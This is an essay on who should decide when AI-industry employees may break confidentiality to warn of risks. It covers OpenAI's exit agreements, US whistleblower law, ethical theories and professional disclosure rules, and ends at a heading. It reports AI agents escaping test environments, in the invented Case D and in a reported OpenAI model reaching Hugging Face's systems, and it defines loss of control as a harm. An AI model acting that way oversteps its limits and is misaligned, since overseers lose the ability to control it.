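# Who should decide which AI risks are serious enough to justify breaking confidentiality

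## What employees sign, and the question it raises

Staff at artificial intelligence (AI) companies see test results, security reports and internal disputes that the public does not. Like employees at many technology companies, they sign contracts that forbid them to share this information, and some have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company at all. Few people think such promises hold in every circumstance. An engineer who learns that a product is about to kill its users may say so, whatever her contract says. People disagree about how bad and how likely a danger must be to justify breaking confidentiality, and about whether the employee, the company, a regulator or a court should decide.

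The disagreement matters in practice because outsiders know little about the newest AI systems. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) argue that often only the people who helped create a model can identify its risks. A disclosure (passing information about a risk or a wrong to someone inside or outside the company) may then be the only way a government learns of a problem before it does damage.

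### Two kinds of agreement

A confidentiality agreement, also called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a contract not to reveal an employer's non-public information. Employees usually sign one when they join. The court order in *BofI Federal Bank v. Erhart et al*, a dispute between a bank and a former employee, describes an ordinary example. The bank made signing a condition of employment, and the agreement forbade unauthorised disclosure of the bank's "Trade Secrets" and "Confidential Information".

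A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise the company, even by stating facts that are true and already public. An engineer who has signed only a confidentiality agreement can tell a journalist that her employer is reckless, but she cannot hand over the test result that convinced her. If she has also signed a non-disparagement agreement, she cannot even repeat a criticism that has already appeared in a newspaper.

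Employees who are free to criticise their company are still bound by their confidentiality agreements. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote publicly in 2026 that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and glad that he could say so, in a post reproduced in thezvi's newsletter article *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company accused them of breaking its policies on handling sensitive information. The three call that a pretext for punishing them over safety advocacy or their work with outside researchers, and Balesni denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right, but in either case Korbak's permission to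 criticise OpenAI was no defence against an accusation of breaching confidentiality.

Employees have more to lose by breaking confidentiality because AI companies give them much of their compensation as equity, a share in the company that "vests", or becomes the employee's own, after a period of service. Business Insider notes that equity often makes up most of a technology worker's package, because employees accept lower salaries in exchange for it. To punish a breach of an ordinary contract, a company has to sue and prove its loss. If it can cancel equity instead, the employee loses the money first and has to sue to get it back. AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, says in its *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) that whistleblower legislation does not explicitly protect equity, although precedent allows employees to recover it in some cases.

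### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had tied both kinds of agreement to its employees' equity. Daniel Kokotajlo had resigned in April after two years on the company's governance and safety teams, where he worked mostly on forecasting. On 11 May, in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, he confirmed that he had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left and that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* records press estimates that the equity was worth $1.7 million to $2 million. He added that he was still not fully free to speak, because he had accepted confidentiality obligations when he joined.

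Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit papers in Vox. According to the central passage, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, the agreement barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even acknowledging that it existed was a violation. Anyone who declined to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all vested equity. The ban on mentioning the agreement helps to explain why so few outsiders had heard of it until someone who had refused to sign made the terms public.

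Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Vox and then by Business Insider, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded the day after the Vox report. Davies (2024), in *OpenAI changes exit contracts so employees can leave without having equity revoked*, reported that Altman confirmed the clause existed, said OpenAI had never used it, and wrote that he had not known about it but should have. Within days, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat.

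On 23 May OpenAI told its former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed (quoted in NBC Bay Area's *OpenAI sends internal memo releasing former employees from controversial exit agreements*). It also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones, except where the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. It is hard to establish how many people this freed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) refers to a majority of past employees. AIWI's case study cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed and counts five who have said publicly that the company released them.

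AIWI reports that Anthropic, like its rival OpenAI, had non-disparagement language in its standard severance agreements until June 2024, when it began removing the language. Anthropic also said that it would not enforce the old clauses.

These retreats were voluntary. As Bullock and Arnold observe, OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had allowed it to propose the contracts, and any other AI company could propose similar ones. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn". Other insiders filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices US financial markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* dates the covering letter to 1 July.

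The complainants objected to more than the exit papers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports their allegations that OpenAI's employment, severance and non-disclosure agreements could have penalised workers who raised concerns with federal regulators, and that the agreements required workers to waive the payments federal law offers to whistleblowers. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, which are disclosures an employer cannot legally punish. On 1 August Senator Charles Grassley wrote to Altman to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether it had agreed (Grassley, 2024). AIWI knows of no public SEC action on the complaint.

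### What US law already limits

The complaint had a legal basis because American courts can refuse to enforce a contract, including a promise of secrecy, where enforcement would damage the public interest. Matthew Erhart, the former employee in the BofI case, relied on this principle when the bank sued him over confidential information he had passed on. According to Littler, an employment law firm, the interests the court weighed in the bank's favor were the freedom to make contracts, the protection of trade secrets, the privacy of customers, and an employer's interest in stopping staff from taking sensitive personnel files. The court weighed these against the policy of encouraging employees to report unlawful acts without fear of retaliation. The judge held that this policy "clearly outweighs" the interest in enforcement, according to National Law Review's *Court Rules Whistleblowers Can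 Use Confidential Company Documents to Expose Fraud*.

The ruling helps employees less than that phrase suggests. It came from one trial court and concerned reports of unlawful conduct. An employee deciding whether to speak has to guess how a different judge would weigh different facts, and learns the answer only after the company has sued.

A federal regulation gives firmer protection but covers fewer disclosures. SEC Rule 21F-17(a), whose text appears in eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about "a possible securities law violation". Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule exempts certain information connected with the legal representation of a client. Whistleblower Network News, a publication with ties to the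 complainants' lawyers, says that the SEC's rules bind privately held companies as well as listed ones. Some lawyers have questioned whether the SEC had the authority to bind every "person", but National Law Review's *Still More Whether SEC Exceeded Its Authority Adopting Rule 21F-17* reports that a federal court in New York rejected the challenge.

In 2016, Congress added an immunity for some disclosures of trade secrets. Under section 1833(b) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, nobody is liable under trade secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers disclosures in a lawsuit filing made under seal, and it applies to contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in any contract that governs confidential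 information, and a company that leaves it out cannot recover exemplary damages or attorney's fees from an employee who received no notice. The section does not excuse someone who obtained the material by unlawful access, and its grant of immunity does not mention claims for breach of contract.

These limits mostly depend on a suspected breach of law. So do most statutes against retaliation, which includes dismissal, loss of equity, lawsuits and any other penalty for a disclosure. California's general whistleblower statute protects workers who report a violation of any law or regulation, but not those who report a serious public danger that breaks no law, as LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) finds that most other states have similar laws and names New York as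 the exception, while AIWI's guide says "a few states" have a broader standard.

Bullock and Arnold illustrate the consequence with a hypothetical. A routine evaluation finds that a company's new model, when prompted in ways that bypass its safeguards, can plan and carry out cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to match its competitors, the company adds protections that its own staff think are easy to evade, publicly misstates the test results, and releases the model. It is highly uncertain whether any of this is illegal, because few laws address AI development directly. An employee who confidentially reported the results to a government agency might have no remedy if the company fired her.

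She could try to present her concern as a securities matter, for instance by arguing that the false statements misled investors. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes AI staff as having to attempt this or rely on patchy state laws. This approach works only if the company has said something false that matters to investors. If the company ran the same risk but described it honestly, or said nothing about it, she might have no violation to report.

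Legislators have begun to fill the gap. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some reports of very large risks, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would protect reports of serious dangers whether or not the employer had broken a law. Both need a test other than illegality for deciding which disclosures qualify. Without one, an employee could reveal trade secrets over any decision she disliked, and Bullock and Arnold themselves warn that too broad a law would let disgruntled staff pass technical secrets to competitors. The usual test is a harm threshold, the least harm or risk of harm at which a rule permits or protects a disclosure.

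### Three questions that are easy to confuse

"Was she allowed to say that?" can mean at least three things, and the answers need not agree.

The moral question is whether the danger was serious enough, and the evidence good enough, to outweigh a promise she made freely and the harm the disclosure might do. The protection question is whether the law forbids her employer to punish her. The contract question is whether a court would enforce the confidentiality agreement against her, by awarding damages or ordering her to stop.

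The employee in the cyberattack hypothetical probably acted rightly, and a court might well refuse to enforce her NDA on public policy grounds, but she could still lose her job without a remedy. Similarly, the trade-secret immunity blocks liability under trade secret law but does not itself prohibit a dismissal. The law can also protect a disclosure when the moral case for it is poor. Rule 21F-17 contains no test of motive or seriousness, so it covers an employee who reports a trivial securities violation to the SEC out of spite.

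A ruling that the contract is unenforceable may also come too late to help the employee. Bullock and Arnold think courts might well refuse to enforce broad NDAs against genuine whistleblowers, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even when the lawsuit would fail. Kokotajlo had to decide what to do about his equity before anyone had tested whether the company could lawfully take it.

### Four test cases

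A harm threshold is easier to judge against particular facts than in the abstract. In each of the following four invented cases, an employee has signed a confidentiality agreement and knows the facts from internal information.

- **Case A, the hiring tool.** A company sells software that ranks job applicants. Its managers know that the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and they keep selling it.
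- **Case B, the chatbot.** A company's chatbot has encouraged self-harm in a few teenagers, one at a time, in separate conversations.
- **Case C, the pathogen.** A new model may help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The company's evaluators disagree about the chance that releasing it leads to disaster: some put it at 1%, others at 10%.
- **Case D, the escaped agent.** An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own over an extended period, left its test environment during an evaluation and reached computer systems belonging to outside organisations. It injured nobody.

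## When preventing harm justifies breaking a promise of secrecy

An employee who reveals a danger needs a reason that outweighs her promise, whatever the law does for her afterwards. The usual moral argument has four steps:

1. A promise of secrecy binds the person who made it.
2. It does not bind unconditionally.
3. Preventing serious harm to other people can outweigh it.
4. An employee is sometimes the only person able to prevent that harm.

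If all four claims hold, breaking confidentiality is sometimes right. Critics have attacked each of them.

### Does the promise bind at all?

Many philosophers treat whistleblowing as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it is wrong unless something outweighs it. In *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing*, Boot (2019) discusses people who leak state secrets and lists the broken promise as one of the reasons for this view. The business ethicist Ronald Duska sees no conflict to resolve. According to a chapter summary from Oxford University Press, he argues that a company is not the sort of thing anyone can owe loyalty to. CIO Wiki explains the reasoning behind his view, which is that employment is an exchange of money for labour, and this is not enough to create a duty of loyalty.

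Duska's argument may show that employees owe a company no loyalty, but it doesn't release them from their promises, since people must honor contracts even with strangers for whom they feel nothing. How the company obtained the promise matters more than whether employees owe it loyalty. A candidate asked to sign a confidentiality agreement on joining can still turn down the job, whereas OpenAI presented its exit agreements to people who had already earned the equity they stood to lose by refusing. A promise made under that threat has less moral weight.

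Eslami (2023), in *Pro Tanto Wrongness and the Case of Whistleblowing*, argues that whistleblowing should not be labeled *pro tanto* wrong, because one could just as well label it *pro tanto* right, which would also be a mistake. The four-step argument does not depend on the label, because an employee who made a specific promise has a specific reason to stay silent, whether or not disclosures in general are wrong.

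The exception to secrecy exists for people outside the contract. The users of a dangerous product never agreed to the engineer's silence, and she and her employer cannot bargain away the users' safety. A defender of strict secrecy might object that a promise with an exception for whatever the promiser later finds important is hardly a promise, and that companies share test results with staff because they expect silence even from those who disagree with a decision. But the exception does not have to depend on the engineer's opinion alone. It can rest on a test that someone else applies afterwards, as American judges already do when they refuse to enforce secrecy against the public interest.

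### Who does the weighing?

According to Boot, the most common complaint against people who leak state secrets is that they make a decision that belongs to elected officials, and so claim more than an equal say in public affairs. The same complaint applies to an engineer who decides on everyone's behalf to disclose information about a model. It is weaker against her because nobody elected her company's executives, but it still has some force. Legislatures wrote the trade secret laws she may be breaking, and her disclosure could itself cause harm. In Case C, a document showing how the model helps a novice make a pathogen might teach readers the method.

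Boot proposes a legal defence with three conditions. The disclosure must serve the public interest, it must be a last resort, and the discloser must minimise the harm it does. The defence fails entirely if the disclosure does not serve the public interest. If it does, but one or both of the other conditions are not met, Boot would usually let the defence reduce the sentence. An evaluator in Case C could meet the harm condition by reporting the test result and the disputed estimates to a suitable authority while withholding the method.

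The claim that only the employee can prevent the harm is the easiest to exaggerate. A dozen colleagues may have read the same evaluation, and each can assume that another will speak up. Bullock and Arnold point out that outsiders often cannot see a model's risks. This supports the claim for insiders as a group, because if none of them speaks up, nobody will. But it does not establish which insider should speak up or how much she should sacrifice.

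Whistleblowers can sacrifice a lot. In a 1999 study cited in *Whistle-blowing and morality* (Bouville, 2007), Rothschild and Miethe found that two thirds of the whistleblowers they interviewed had lost their jobs or had to retire, and had been blacklisted in their field; 84% suffered severe depression or anxiety. This sample may overstate the risk for employees whose companies took the warning well. The risk matters much more to whether an employee is obliged to speak than to whether she is permitted to.

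### De George's conditions

The business ethicist Richard De George built his account on the difference between being allowed to speak and having to. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording. As "a rule of thumb", De George holds that engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public with information about a product's safety if:

- the product will do "serious and considerable" harm;
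- they have made their concerns known to their superiors; and
- having got no satisfaction from their immediate superiors, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

Going public becomes a moral obligation only if two further conditions hold. The engineer must have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that he is right and company policy is wrong. There must also be strong evidence that going public "will in fact prevent the threatened serious harm".

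De George requires documented evidence only when disclosure is a duty, not when it is merely permitted. Read literally, his criteria allow an engineer to go to the press with a sincere hunch about a lethal defect, provided the board has turned her away and the hunch is correct. That seems too permissive, given the harm a false alarm can do to colleagues and customers. In *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017), Manohar Kumar and Daniele Santoro require every disclosure to be informative, truthful and backed by evidence, and the person making it to have a proper intent. Bouville objects to tests of motive, suggesting that he should still thank someone who saves his life out of greed or revenge.

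Bouville mainly disputes De George's view that whistleblowing can be a duty. The two extra conditions leave out harm to the employee, so an engineer with good documents and a good chance of success must speak even if it ruins her. Bouville points out that almost anyone could sell their house, send the money to people who are starving, and save more lives than a whistleblower does. Since hardly anyone does this, he concludes that people who call whistleblowing obligatory set a rule for others that they do not follow themselves. Boot takes a middle position in *Obligatory Whistleblowing*. He describes an obligation to remedy wrongdoing, but one that other moral reasons, such as avoiding harm to others, can outweigh.

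Bouville's comparison overlooks one difference. A homeowner did not cause the famine, but an engineer may have helped to build the dangerous product.

### Davis: complicity in place of harm

The philosopher Michael Davis made that difference the centre of his theory. Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argues that the standard theory, of which De George's is the best-known version, does not fit what is known about whistleblowers. Any theory can survive a few anomalies, but he finds "a flood of exceptions". Three problems stand out:

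- **Burden.** The standard theory derives the duty from a general obligation to prevent harm to others. Most people think that obligation lapses when the cost to oneself is very high, and for whistleblowers it usually is.
- **Missing harm.** Many admired whistleblowers exposed a wrong that threatened nobody with injury.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm they warn about, so a duty that depends on success would rarely apply.

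Davis's test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had argued against launching *Challenger*, and after it broke apart in 1986, he testified to the presidential commission investigating the disaster. The seven astronauts were already dead, but his testimony could keep the official record honest. Davis thinks calling a false record a "harm" stretches the word until it means little more than "moral wrong".

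Davis thinks whistleblowers are usually deeply involved in the activity they reveal. *Whistleblowing* (Oxford University Press) quotes him as saying that their obligation comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm". On his account, an employee must disclose if she works voluntarily for a legitimate organisation, learned what she knows through that work, and believes, correctly and with good grounds, that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she speaks. Because the duty rests on her own part in the wrong, it holds even when disclosure requires sacrifice or is unlikely to succeed. Jing's *Speaking Truth to Power* makes the general point that complicity is wrong in itself, whatever the wrongdoing leads to.

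Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread both the theory and the model cases, including *Challenger*. His own theory also has a threshold, since the wrongdoing must be "serious", and someone still has to decide what counts as serious. It gives an employee no duty to disclose a danger she discovers by chance if her work doesn't contribute to it.

The two theories give different results on the four test cases. Davis's theory easily applies to an engineer who maintains the ranking system in Case A, because she is complicit in a plain wrong. De George's rule of thumb is harder to apply, because it concerns product safety and the software injures nobody. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing balancing moral courage with moral responsibility* gives a broader version of his first condition, which covers serious or considerable harm to employees or the public from a firm's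 product or policy. Lost careers might count as such harm.

In Case B, several teenagers have already suffered physical harm. De George would let an employee go public once the board had refused to act. On Davis's theory, whether the employee may do so depends largely on what the managers know, because a company that has just discovered the conversations and is fixing the chatbot may be doing nothing wrong.

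Case C is hard for both De George and Davis. De George writes of harm that a product "will" do, and a 1% or 10% chance of disaster does not fit that wording. His condition on evidence almost certainly fails too, since trained evaluators of the same model differ tenfold in their estimates. So he imposes no duty to speak, and he permits it only if "will" is read loosely enough to include a small chance of an enormous loss. Davis requires the release to be seriously wrong, and the evaluators' disagreement leaves that unresolved.

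The agent in Case D injured nobody, so De George's theory applies only if the employee expects a worse escape. Davis's theory could already apply if the company hid the intrusion from the organisations whose systems the agent reached, because the concealment would be a wrong even if no damage followed.

The complicity theory and the harm theory are both needed. Complicity explains why an engineer may owe the public more than a bystander does, and why a wrong that injures no one can deserve exposure. But only a theory based on harm explains why a danger that would kill thousands matters even if no one behaved badly.

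### What the discloser does to colleagues

Both theories concentrate on the public and the employee, while the philosopher Sissela Bok paid more attention to the people inside the organisation. In *Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibilities*, Bok (1980) describes whistleblowers as sounding an alarm from within their own organisation to expose neglect or abuse that threatens the public interest. She considers this often justified, but hard because it involves dissent, a breach of loyalty, and accusation. OStatic's *Critical Issue Analysis Does Blowing The Whistle Violate Company Loyalty?*, a student essay, contrasts her view with that of the philosopher Robert Larmer, who holds that trying to stop a company's wrongdoing can itself be an act of loyalty.

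The three elements vary in strength from case to case. In Case A the accusation is serious because the employee says that particular managers knowingly kept selling a discriminatory product. Fairness to them requires accurate evidence and a recipient who will hear their side. An evaluator in Case C who gives the higher estimate is mostly dissenting from her colleagues, and perhaps nobody has concealed anything. She owes them a fair account of their reasoning, and leaving out their estimate would mislead whoever has to act on her report.

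Larmer's reply works when a company's leaders would, on reflection, want to know about the danger. Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola, whose theory Jing summarises, go further and treat whistleblowing as part of an employee's role, a way for an organisation to correct itself. Jing objects that this assumes the organisation is already open to correction. Neither idea gives much help to an employee whose managers know about the danger and have chosen to accept it.

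### Professions with a written threshold

De George's standard of "serious and considerable" and Davis's standard of "serious" leave the employee to judge whether a case is bad enough. Lawyers, therapists and doctors have faced the same difficulty for longer, and their professional rules specify when a danger to others overrides confidentiality.

| | Threshold | Who set it | Who applies it | Who reviews it |
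|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US lawyers** | May disclose to prevent "reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm" | The American Bar Association (ABA) wrote the model; states adopt their own versions | The lawyer | State disciplinary bodies and courts |
| **California therapists** | Must take reasonable care to protect the victim if a patient presents a serious danger of violence | The state's Supreme Court; the legislature later narrowed liability | The therapist | Courts, usually after someone has been hurt |
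| **UK doctors** | May disclose if silence may expose others to a risk of death or serious harm | The General Medical Council (GMC), the statutory regulator | The doctor | The GMC, medical tribunals and courts |

The threshold for lawyers in ABA Model Rule 1.6 is less strict than "reasonably certain" suggests, because the official commentary counts a present and substantial threat of later harm. For example, if a client has accidentally discharged toxic waste into a town's water supply, the lawyer may warn the authorities without knowing which residents will fall ill. By analogy, an employee in Case B would not need to know which teenager would be harmed next. A 1% chance of disaster in Case C is much harder to fit under the rule, despite the number of lives at stake. The rule's exceptions for financial injury are narrower and apply only when the client used the lawyer's services in a crime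 or fraud, so they would not help in Case A.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic, told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman. The campus police briefly detained him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. The case led to the rule for therapists. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises such a danger, or should recognise it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim, which may mean warning her or calling the police. Psychiatrists had objected that they could not reliably predict violence. The court answered that it expected only reasonable skill. California's legislature later limited liability to cases where the patient had communicated a serious threat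 against a reasonably identifiable victim. That limit would exclude Case B, where the next victim could be any user, and Case C, where it could be almost anyone.

The GMC's guidance refers to "risk" without setting a minimum probability, so of the three it fits Case C best. Under the guidance, a doctor should weigh the benefit of disclosure against both the patient's interest in secrecy and the public's interest in a confidential medical service. If the risk is grave enough to outweigh both, the doctor should disclose promptly to an appropriate person or authority.

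In all three professions, the person who holds the secret first decides whether the danger is serious enough to report, and someone other than the client or patient reviews that decision. None of the three lets the client or patient who poses the danger make it.

### Does the comparison hold for AI staff?

Lawyers and doctors keep secrets largely because, as the textbook chapter *Confidentiality and its limits* puts it, clients will not be honest with professionals who cannot keep secrets. A company is not confiding in its engineers when it shows them a test result they produced themselves. Its claim to secrecy rests on commercial interests, which suggests that a lesser danger should be enough to override it. But some of what the company holds deserves stronger protection. The conversations in Case B belong to vulnerable teenagers, much as medical records belong to patients, and the technical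 details in Case C could be dangerous in anyone's hands. In both cases, the employee can usually describe the risk without sharing the sensitive material.

AI staff are also more directly involved in the danger than the psychologist whose patient killed Tarasoff, since he had no part in the killing. An engineer who trained the model in Case C helped create the risk, so on Davis's theory she has a stronger duty to speak if releasing the model is wrong.

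Engineers are a closer comparison than doctors because they too build things for employers and clients. National Academies' *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* cites rules that rank public health and safety above client confidentiality. Carper, in a commentary on an engineering ethics case, notes that the American Society of Civil Engineers requires members to report unsafe conditions they discover at work, even if the client objects. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered the case of an engineer who alleged wasteful defence spending but no danger to safety. Its ethics board thought it too narrow to dismiss the case because safety was not at stake, but it left going public to personal conscience and declined to impose a general duty. Employees in Case A would be in much the same position, free in conscience to speak but not required to by any professional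 rule.

The comparison fails because AI work lacks equivalent professional institutions. Nobody needs a licence to train or test an AI model, and no professional body can discipline the people who do. A lawyer unsure whether a threat is serious enough can often ask her state bar's ethics advisers before she acts, and if a client demands silence she can point to rules that bind her. An evaluator in Case C has only her contract, her own judgement and any lawyer she can afford. AI researchers could form a society and write their own threshold, as the civil engineers did, but it would have no power over employers, and a member who followed its rule could still lose her job and equity.

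## Which kinds of harm count, from biased decisions to loss of human control

The professional rules for lawyers and doctors refer to death and serious injury, because those are the dangers that clients and patients usually pose to other people. Staff at AI companies see a wider range of dangers. One engineer may know that a product treats women unfairly, while another fears that a future model will escape human control. Both would call the danger serious, but they may mean different things by "serious".

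### From unfair decisions to extinction

Algorithmic discrimination has been documented for years. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), which the law professor Sonia Katyal wrote around 2019, collects examples. Facebook's algorithms sorted users by "ethnic affinity", and advertisers could exclude some of the groups. The company first defended the categories, then removed them from housing, credit and employment advertisements. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge alleging that another Facebook tool let employers show job advertisements only to men. Its lawyers had trouble identifying plaintiffs because women who were not shown the advertisements did not know to complain.

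Manipulation and loss of privacy can occur together. Christopher Wylie, who had worked for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, revealed that the firm had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles to target people with political advertisements matched to their personalities. Katyal counts him among the few technology whistleblowers who have risked liability for breaking a non-disclosure agreement.

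AI products can also injure the people who use them, as in Case B, or help someone attack others, as in Case C. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. Sayidali and colleagues describe a small version that has already happened, in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Human extinction is the most extreme possibility, and AI companies have called the risk from their technology "existential".

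In *The Open Letter*, a response to the 2024 "right to warn" letter, the computer scientist Kristian Hammond names bias, misinformation and loss of control as "the real dangers", without ranking them. He was disappointed that the signatories had written about their contracts instead. An unranked list is enough for his purpose of getting people to speak up, but a legislator has to decide which of these dangers justify breaking a contract.

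### What "serious" can mean

When people disagree about whether a danger is serious, often one is thinking of how badly it hurts each victim and another of how many victims there are. It also matters whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether it is happening now or only predicted. The table gives rough entries for typical cases.

| Harm | Severity for each victim | Number of victims | Can anyone undo it? | Present or predicted? |
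|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discrimination** | Usually moderate, such as a lost job or loan | One to millions | Partly, with corrections and compensation | Present |
| **Loss of privacy** | Often slight, sometimes severe | Often millions | Rarely, once the data has spread | Present |
| **Manipulation and misinformation** | Often slight, sometimes severe | Often millions | Partly | Present, but hard to measure |
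| **Harm to individual users** | Up to death | Often few known cases | Not after death or lasting injury | Present |
| **Misuse for weapons or cyberattack** | From financial loss to death | A few to millions | Some financial losses, but no deaths | Cyberattacks present; a mass-casualty weapon predicted |
| **Loss of control** | From nothing to death | Unknown | Small escapes, yes; a large one, perhaps not | Small escapes present; a large one predicted |
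| **Extinction** | Death | Everyone | No | Predicted |

Suppose the software in Case A has unfairly denied 10,000 women a chance at a job, and the chatbot in Case B has led three teenagers to hurt themselves. Either case can reasonably be ranked as worse, because Case A has more victims but the harm in Case B is more severe. The American Bar Association's rule lets lawyers break confidentiality over a single likely death or substantial injury, whereas SB 53's catastrophic-risk test for physical harm also depends on the number of victims.

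How long an employee should wait depends partly on whether the harm can be undone. The company in Case A can correct its software and compensate the applicants, so another month of internal argument may be tolerable, although it would harm the women rejected during that month. If the company in Case C lets anyone download its model, it cannot get the copies back, so a warning after the release is much less useful.

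Present harm is easier to prove than predicted harm. The employee in Case A can produce the rankings, but the evaluator in Case C has only an estimate that her colleagues dispute. A threshold that requires firm proof will therefore tend to exclude the largest dangers. Requiring enormous harm instead will exclude the best-documented ones.

### Three disputes short of catastrophe

Three public disputes show how companies have answered employees who raised concerns about bias, offensive content or harm to users.

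Timnit Gebru worked on Google's Ethical AI team until December 2020, when she left after an argument over a research paper. MIT Technology Review (2020) obtained a draft from one of her co-authors, the linguist Emily Bender. The draft described the risks of large language models, the systems trained on vast amounts of text that now power chatbots. According to VentureBeat, which also obtained a draft, it covered who benefits from such models, who suffers from them, and whether one can be too big.

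Google asked Gebru to withdraw the paper. According to The Next Web (2020), Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, said the authors had been told that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" and given feedback on why. Gebru objected to how Google had handled the review. She told a supervisor that she would resign after a transition period if the company did not address her concerns, and Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, Fortune (2020) reported on 3 December. The company also criticised an email she had sent to an internal list. A second Fortune article (2020) reports her account that Google fired her over that email, in which she accused the company of giving only lip service to diversity.

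Dean called her conditions an ultimatum in a message to staff. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published that message alongside her own. The two sides largely agree that she set conditions but disagree about whether that amounted to resigning.

Gebru's case was mainly a dispute over who controls publication, since her paper was general research that did not accuse Google of a crime or predict a disaster. An exception to confidentiality would have done little for her. She would have needed protection against retaliation, and a law limited to illegal conduct or catastrophe would probably not have covered the paper.

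Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported in December 2023 that he could get around some of the safeguards in DALL·E 3, the OpenAI image model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He told GeekWire that Microsoft closed his security report the same day and suggested he contact OpenAI. He did, and says he heard nothing back. On 14 December he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. His manager told him that Microsoft's lawyers demanded he delete the letter, and he did.

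Jones then wrote to members of Congress and Washington's attorney general. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The letter to the board, Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, offered more than 200 examples of worrying images. The prompt "car accident", for instance, had produced an image of a woman in underwear kneeling in front of a car. He had asked Microsoft to withdraw the product, or at least add warnings and stop rating the app as suitable for everyone. He also complained that reports sent to the address for AI concerns went to five employees and got no tracking number.

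Microsoft and OpenAI told GeekWire that they had investigated and that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety systems. Microsoft added that it had recommended its internal channels, and Jones replied that he had used them. The companies' denial covers the vulnerability he reported in December, but not his later complaint that harmless prompts produced sexualised images without any bypass. GZERO Media reports that Microsoft began blocking some of the prompts he had identified. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the FTC confirmed receiving his letter and declined further comment.

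Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica for verified adults. OpenAI dismissed her in January 2026 after a leave of absence. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her views on the product or any other issue she might have raised. Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* reports that an advisory council on well-being and AI had also asked the company to reconsider the launch.

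Sayidali and colleagues add that Beiermeister had also raised child-safety concerns, and they point out how hard it is to prove that such a dismissal is retaliation. The timing is suspicious but not proof. Her objections show how one launch can raise different kinds of harm. Whether to offer erotica to adults is mostly a policy choice, while a failure to protect children could injure people the product was never meant to reach.

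### The case for a wide category

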